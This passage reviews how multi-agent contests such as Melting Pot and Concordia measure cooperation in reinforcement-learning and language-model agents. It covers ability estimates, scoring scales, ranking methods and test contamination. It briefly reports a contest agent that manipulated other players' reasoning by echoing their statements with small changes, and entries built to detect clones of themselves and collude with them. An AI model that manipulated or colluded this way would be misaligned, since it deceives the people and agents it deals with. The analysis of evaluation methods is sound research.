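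The model can't separate these possibilities because it doesn't include the game. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that games could bias the estimates and say they didn't have enough data to model this. The omission matters particularly for the winner, which did badly in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Reciprocity is one of the main challenges in that game, so the winner's low reciprocity estimate could reflect a poor strategy there, even though its *Clean Up* agents adjust to what other players do.

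Differences in the baselines could have a similar effect. If the 2022 agents were especially weak in some game, contest entries could easily get very high normalized scores in it. A demand that was rare in that game would then seem to lower scores, even if it made nothing harder.

### How well the demands predict scores

Tešić and colleagues compare their layouts with *assessors*, models that predict an entry's score from the features of a scenario without inferring abilities. One assessor is linear regression, which gives each demand a fixed effect on the score. The others are XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and tabPFN, a neural network for making predictions from small tables. The comparison also includes a baseline that always predicts the entry's mean score.

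The layouts and the assessors beat the baseline for most entries. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layouts, and linear regression was about as accurate. These results are evidence that the demands help predict scores, but not that the hidden abilities are real, since models that don't include abilities predict scores just as well.

All the models predicted scores poorly for several entries, so the researchers limited their ability profiles to entries with an $R^2$ above 0.25. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for, so up to three-quarters of the variation could be unexplained in the entries they kept.

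This filter could also remove the best cooperators. If an entry did as well in scenarios with the labelled demands as in those without them, the demands would not predict its scores, and its $R^2$ would be close to zero. An entry that did equally badly in every scenario would be removed for the same reason. The profiles therefore describe entries whose performance depends on the labelled demands, and may not be typical of the contest.

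The test of predictive power was also easier than it might seem, because the researchers split the scores by block rather than by scenario. With 16 blocks per scenario, a random split would almost certainly put some blocks from every scenario in the fitting data. A good result therefore shows that the model can predict more episodes of the scenarios it was fitted on. Testing whether it can predict new scenarios would have required holding out whole scenarios.

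Treating the blocks as separate evidence probably also makes the estimates look too precise. The range of likely base chances is about 0.01 wide for an entry with 80 episodes and about 0.02 wide for one with 20, even though both kinds of entry played the same 51 scenarios. Extra episodes make each scenario's score more exact, but they don't add new examples of reciprocity or forgiveness.

### The earlier analysis in the contest report

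In the contest report, Trivedi and colleagues had already tried measurement layouts on eight entries. They used only four of the 16 labels (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility) but added the four games as features, so each entry had a separate ability for each game. Their version of the model subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts each difference to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies these numbers together.

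The winner's best entry did very well on the visitor, defence and flexibility abilities. An entry from team 11 did badly on most abilities but had the highest estimate for *Allelopathic Harvest*. As in the later study, the overall ranking was a poor guide to how entries ranked on particular kinds of scenario.

This analysis used one average score per scenario and held back 10% of the data for testing. The layouts therefore had to predict scenarios they hadn't been fitted to, which is a harder test than the one in 2025, though a very small one, with about five scenarios per entry in each of three repetitions. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives the following average errors:

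| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry's mean score | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost assessor | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The baseline figure doesn't match the errors listed for the eight entries, which average 0.055. It would match if team 11's error were 0.012 instead of the printed 0.120, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. With that correction, the layout did no better than the mean score for two of the eight entries.

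The assessor's advantage comes partly from having more data. It learned from all eight entries together, so it could use the other entries' scores in a scenario to predict one entry's score there, while each layout learned from only about 46 scores from a single entry. Still, the features that mattered most to the assessor were visitor, *Clean Up* and *Territory: Rooms*. The last two are games, and the 2025 model leaves out information about the game.

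### Better labels

Tešić and colleagues recommend that future contests use labels that don't duplicate one another and that each apply to more scenarios. Both changes would make it easier to separate abilities. They also recommend demands that correlate negatively with performance, but that correlation depends on which agents are entered. If every entry played well with reciprocators, reciprocity would no longer lower scores and so wouldn't meet this criterion, even though the scenarios still required it.

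Organizers could get more direct evidence by changing one demand at a time within a single game. In *Clean Up*, for instance, they could run two scenarios with the same number of bots, one with bots that clean only if others do and one with bots that clean on a fixed schedule. Comparing an entry's returns in the two scenarios would show how it copes with partners that respond to its behaviour, without first estimating how good it is at *Clean Up*.

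## The Concordia contest: the same test design for language-model agents

In the autumn of 2024, several organizers of the 2023 contest and designers of Melting Pot ran a follow-up for agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. Concordia is open-source software that simulates social situations in text, without Melting Pot's maps or beams. A player reads a description of its situation and writes the action it is attempting, such as offering a customer some bruised apples for one and a half coins each. Another language model, the Game Master, determines the result and describes what the players observe.

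### From maps to conversations

The contest had five substrates. The organizers tagged each one in advance with the abilities they expected it to require:

| Substrate | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, though tastes differ and pubs may close | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
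| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Strike for higher wages or go to work | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages and win the villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams wrote the code around a language model rather than training one. This code could store memories, do calculations and determine which prompts the model received. Every entry ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team couldn't win by paying for a better one. Entries could call the model only a limited number of times per step. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

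The contest kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes, but each team entered a single agent. Copies of that agent filled the focal slots, replacing the random draw from a varied focal population, though the copies played different characters, each with its own memories and personality.

At least two teams tried to make use of the copies. Secret AIgent's entry looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock's looked for potential colluders and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the main ranking, so this approach did not put either entry near the top, whereas recognizing one's own side had been an easy way to get a top score in *Territory: Rooms*.

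Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, with one submission a day. The final used 14 held-out scenarios, which the organizers made from the same five substrates by changing the time, the place and the number of players. Several teams reported much lower scores in the final than in practice, and Smith and colleagues think overfitting may be the reason.

The organizers also added a round in which the best entries played one another. Leibo and colleagues had mentioned such competitions as an alternative to testing against bots from a single group of designers. The unfamiliar co-players in this round came from different teams, but they all ran on Gemma 2 and probably shared many of its tendencies.

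### What the agents had to do to score

Under the contest's protocol, a focal agent should do well in a scenario if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. If every scenario met this condition, a high score would be direct evidence of cooperation. The organizers of the 2023 contest required only that some successful behaviour also be good for the group.

The final didn't always meet the condition. Smith and colleagues included some uncooperative background players to see whether agents would adapt to them. They also write that the test scenarios offered many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. One team says its agent manipulated other players' reasoning by repeating their statements with small changes.

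Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In the general protocol it depends on the proportion of players who cooperate, while in the account of the contest it is the focal agent's individual return. The two can differ in Haggling, for example, where a merchant who persuades a customer to accept a terrible price has still made a deal. The ranking used the focal agent's returns, so it did not directly count what the background players received.

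A language model also calculated the returns from the events the Game Master described. Melting Pot's software counts apples exactly, but a language model can misread what happened. An agent may therefore gain points for expressing itself clearly, which has little to do with its partners.

### Theoretical bounds and reference agents

The organizers put the scenarios on one scale by scoring the lowest return each scenario allows as 0 and the highest as 1. These *theoretical bounds* come from the rules, whereas Melting Pot's scales came from the returns of actual agents. For example, in a single encounter in the prisoner's dilemma with Melting Pot's payoffs, the rules allow returns from 0 to 5. In the last column, by contrast, 0 is the return of an agent that chooses at random, and 1 is the return of an agent that always makes the best response.

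| What the agent does | Return | Score from theoretical bounds | Score from reference agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Defects against a defector | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Reference agents adjust the scale to each partner, so the best possible response scores 1 against either partner. But the scale is only as good as the reference agents, and in this example cooperating with a cooperator gets the same score as being exploited by a defector.

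Theoretical bounds don't depend on whether some agent learned the game, and a new entry can't change them. But someone has to work out the highest and lowest possible scores from the rules. That is easy when the payoffs are in a table, but hard in *Clean Up*, where the most apples a group could collect depends on random growth and on how the bots react.

They can also make good play look poor. Nobody can score above 0.2 against the defector, and two players who cooperate get only 0.6 each, even though that is the highest total any pair of choices can earn. The average score in the contest was 0.426, which Smith and colleagues take to leave considerable room for progress. There is surely some room, but measuring it would require knowing the best achievable return against each set of background players.

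A few runs had a score of minus infinity, which Smith and colleagues replaced with the theoretical minimum. If those runs failed for technical reasons, as seems likely, a crash gets the same score as the worst possible social behaviour.

### Ranking by pairwise comparison

The organizers ranked the entries mainly by *Elo*, which gives each entry a rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after every comparison. More points move when the result is unexpected. The entries didn't interact with each other in the first round, so a "win" there presumably means a higher score in the same scenario.

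As a check, they used three voting methods, which treat the order of the entries in each scenario as one ballot:

- *Copeland's method* counts how many other entries each one beats on a majority of the ballots.
- *Ranked Pairs* accepts these majority results one at a time, the clearest first, and skips any that would contradict the results already accepted.
- *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds a random mix of entries that no single entry would be expected to beat. The entries in the mix take the top places, and the method starts again with the rest.

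All of these can disagree with an average, as three invented entries show:

| Entry | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean | Entries beaten on most ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1 |

A has the highest mean because of one excellent result, but B and C each beat it in two of the three scenarios. All three voting methods rank B first, C second and A last. Elo would also put B first but would rate A and C about equally, since each wins two of its six comparisons.

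Pairwise ranking limits how much an entry can gain from one extreme score, which had been a concern after the 2023 contest. But it ignores the size of a win, so an entry that does slightly better than the others in most scenarios and very badly in the rest can still come first.

### How far the rankings agreed

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents led under every method, but their tables don't support this. The next table gives the rankings of the main contenders and of the "rational agent", a baseline. The last column covers the final round, in which the five entries with the highest Elo ratings played one another and the baseline.

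| Entry | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final round, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | (not in the final) |
| rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

Only megamind was in the top three every time. An experimental method that treats each run as a separate ballot ranked fluffyagent first and cgcal 13th. Under Copeland's method, megamind beat all 25 others, so it should have finished alone at the top under Ranked Pairs, but it tied there with super_agent. The two tables may be based on different sets of comparisons.

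Much of the disagreement is over small differences. The top four were within 24 Elo points, and on the usual chess scale a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Even the 176-point gap between first and last means winning only about 73%. In the separate analysis of scores, just five agents did significantly better than the rational agent.

The final round changed the order much more. Cgcal won under all four methods, followed by fluffyagent and loss_aversion_agent. Megamind came last by Elo, behind the baseline, and fourth in the voting methods. Megamind was designed to pick the "expert" personality best suited to countering its opponents, while cgcal was designed to find common ground without neglecting its own profit. Six finalists are far too few to conclude that countering works on bots and finding common ground works on other agents, but the reversal does show that an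 agent that succeeds with one set of strangers may not succeed with another.

*MINDGAMES* (2026), a later arena for language-model agents, rates its entries with TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. This would help in a contest like Concordia's, where the entries were closely matched.

### Did the tags test abilities?

Smith and colleagues estimated how scores changed when a scenario had a given tag. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the other tags lowered it too. Smith and colleagues would expect this pattern if the contest successfully tests these abilities.

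We would also expect this if some substrates were just harder than others. The organizers tagged whole substrates, and every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag, so the measured effect of persuasion is the difference between Haggling and everything else. If agents averaged 0.55 in Haggling and 0.40 elsewhere, persuasion would seem to lower scores by 0.15, even if nobody had to persuade anyone. The gap might exist because bargaining over a price is simple, or because Haggling's theoretical maximum is easier to reach.

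Convention following has the same problem, because it applies only to Reality Show. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all apply only to Pub Coordination, so no analysis of these tags can separate their effects. Of the three, Smith and colleagues name only coordination among the tags with the large effects, which suggests that they may have tagged individual scenarios in more detail than the published tags do. *Beyond the high score* shows that the 2023 organizers had labelled each scenario separately.

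Choosing the tags before the contest was an improvement, since the results couldn't influence them, but it doesn't show that a tag names the cause of a low score. The finding that an inferred "persuasion" ability best separates the leading agents from the rational agent doesn't show this either, because an agent that did well everywhere except in Haggling would get the same profile.

As with the 2023 labels, varying one demand within a substrate would separate the explanations. In Labor Collective Action, for example, the background workers could be ready to strike in one scenario and undecided in another, so agents would need to persuade them only in the second.

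### Language models in Melting Pot's own games

Researchers have also run language-model agents on Melting Pot itself. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested an agent of that name on 30 official scenarios from four substrates. Its language model, GPT-4, receives the positions of players and objects as text and writes down guesses about what strategy each other player is following. The agent then uses each guess to predict that player's next move and updates the guess's value $V$:

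$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. The agent trusts a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A value that starts at 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76 over four correct predictions in a row, so the agent trusts the guess after the fourth. A single mistake then lowers the value to 0.23, and the agent considers other guesses again.

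Cross and colleagues report mean returns over five episodes per scenario and compare them with simpler language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents, including the published results for OPRE:

| Scenario | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Running with Scissors: Repeated* 1, bot counters the last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| *Running with Scissors: Arena* 7, seven bots play scissors | 32.1 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
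| *Cooking: Asymmetric* 0, skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| *Cooking: Asymmetric* 2, partner never moves | 426.8 | 398.1 | 62.0 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated* 1, bot always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated* 5, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated* 8, bot cooperates once punished | 42.1 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated* 9, the same with occasional slips | 45.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 |

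Hypothetical Minds had the highest return in 20 of the 30 scenarios. In *Prisoner's Dilemma* it led in only two of ten, and OPRE led in the other eight. Cross and colleagues think OPRE collects tokens more efficiently, while GPT-4 often walks across the map for a token when one is nearby. If so, the returns depend on both skill at moving around and skill at handling partners, and OPRE's lead is weak evidence of which agent understood its partner better.

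The cooking results are more informative, because the kitchen stays the same and only the partner changes. Hypothetical Minds earned about 200 points more with a skilled partner than with one that never moved. Reflexion, a language-model agent that reviews its own mistakes but doesn't form guesses about others, earned 292.6 with the skilled partner and 398.1 with the motionless one, so the skilled partner seems to have hindered it. In *Running with Scissors*, Hypothetical Minds had returns near zero or below until it settled on a guess about the other player, and then its returns rose sharply. This is good evidence that it adapted to an unfamiliar player during the episode.

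But the comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven. Cross and colleagues explained the rules and payoffs to GPT-4 and advised it on how many tokens to collect, and a path-finding program moved the agent. OPRE had to learn all of this from pixels and rewards. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10, which is probably why they ran only five per scenario.

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, ran agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their own versions of *Commons Harvest*. Agents told to be cooperative earned less than agents told to be selfish, and agents with no such instruction earned the most. The cooperative agents rarely zapped anyone, even players who were stripping the trees. All groups were about equally likely to go for the last apple on a tree, so the instruction changed how readily agents zapped others more than how well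 they conserved the apples.

In another test, two of these agents played alongside two bots from an official scenario of *Commons Harvest: Open*, and the bots consistently earned more. The official scenario has five focal players, so the returns aren't comparable with the published baselines.

### When the model may have read the test

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no knowledge of any game, so the test scenarios are new to it as long as it hasn't trained in them. A language model's training data may already include information about them. Agapiou and colleagues published descriptions of the scenarios in 2022, often with the best strategy, and the code is public. Cross and colleagues reprint many of the descriptions in their appendix, which could end up in the training data of later models.

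*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with psychological tests of whether someone understands another person's false belief. Well-known examples and their answers are all over the internet, so a correct answer from a language model is weak evidence of understanding.

Cross and colleagues stress that their prompts don't reveal the bots' strategies. But some of the prompts name Melting Pot and the substrate, which could help GPT-4 draw on descriptions of the bots in its training data. The version they used dates from a year after those descriptions were published, so its training data could have included them. There is no direct evidence that GPT-4 did draw on them.

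Having read the descriptions wouldn't solve every scenario, because the agent would still have to tell a grim reciprocator from an unconditional cooperator by what the bot does. But it would have only a short list of possibilities to consider, and would know the right response to each. It might also know that a bot that defects at first may cooperate after punishment, which it would otherwise have to discover for itself. A high score would then be evidence that the agent can recognize a known type of partner, not that it can work out how to deal with a new one.

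General knowledge of strategies such as tit-for-tat is less of a concern than text about these particular tests, because people also bring what they have read about such strategies to a new partner. Researchers could check whether an agent relies on text about the tests by renaming the games and changing the colours, which should make no difference to an agent that relies on observation. They could also change a bot so that the published advice is wrong, for example by letting a grim reciprocator forgive after three rounds. An agent that never tries cooperating again may be following the old description.

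Gemma 2 was released before the Concordia contest began, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the held-out scenarios. The organizers have since published those scenarios, and newer models may have been trained on them. If a newer model scored higher than the 2024 entries, that training could explain part of the improvement.
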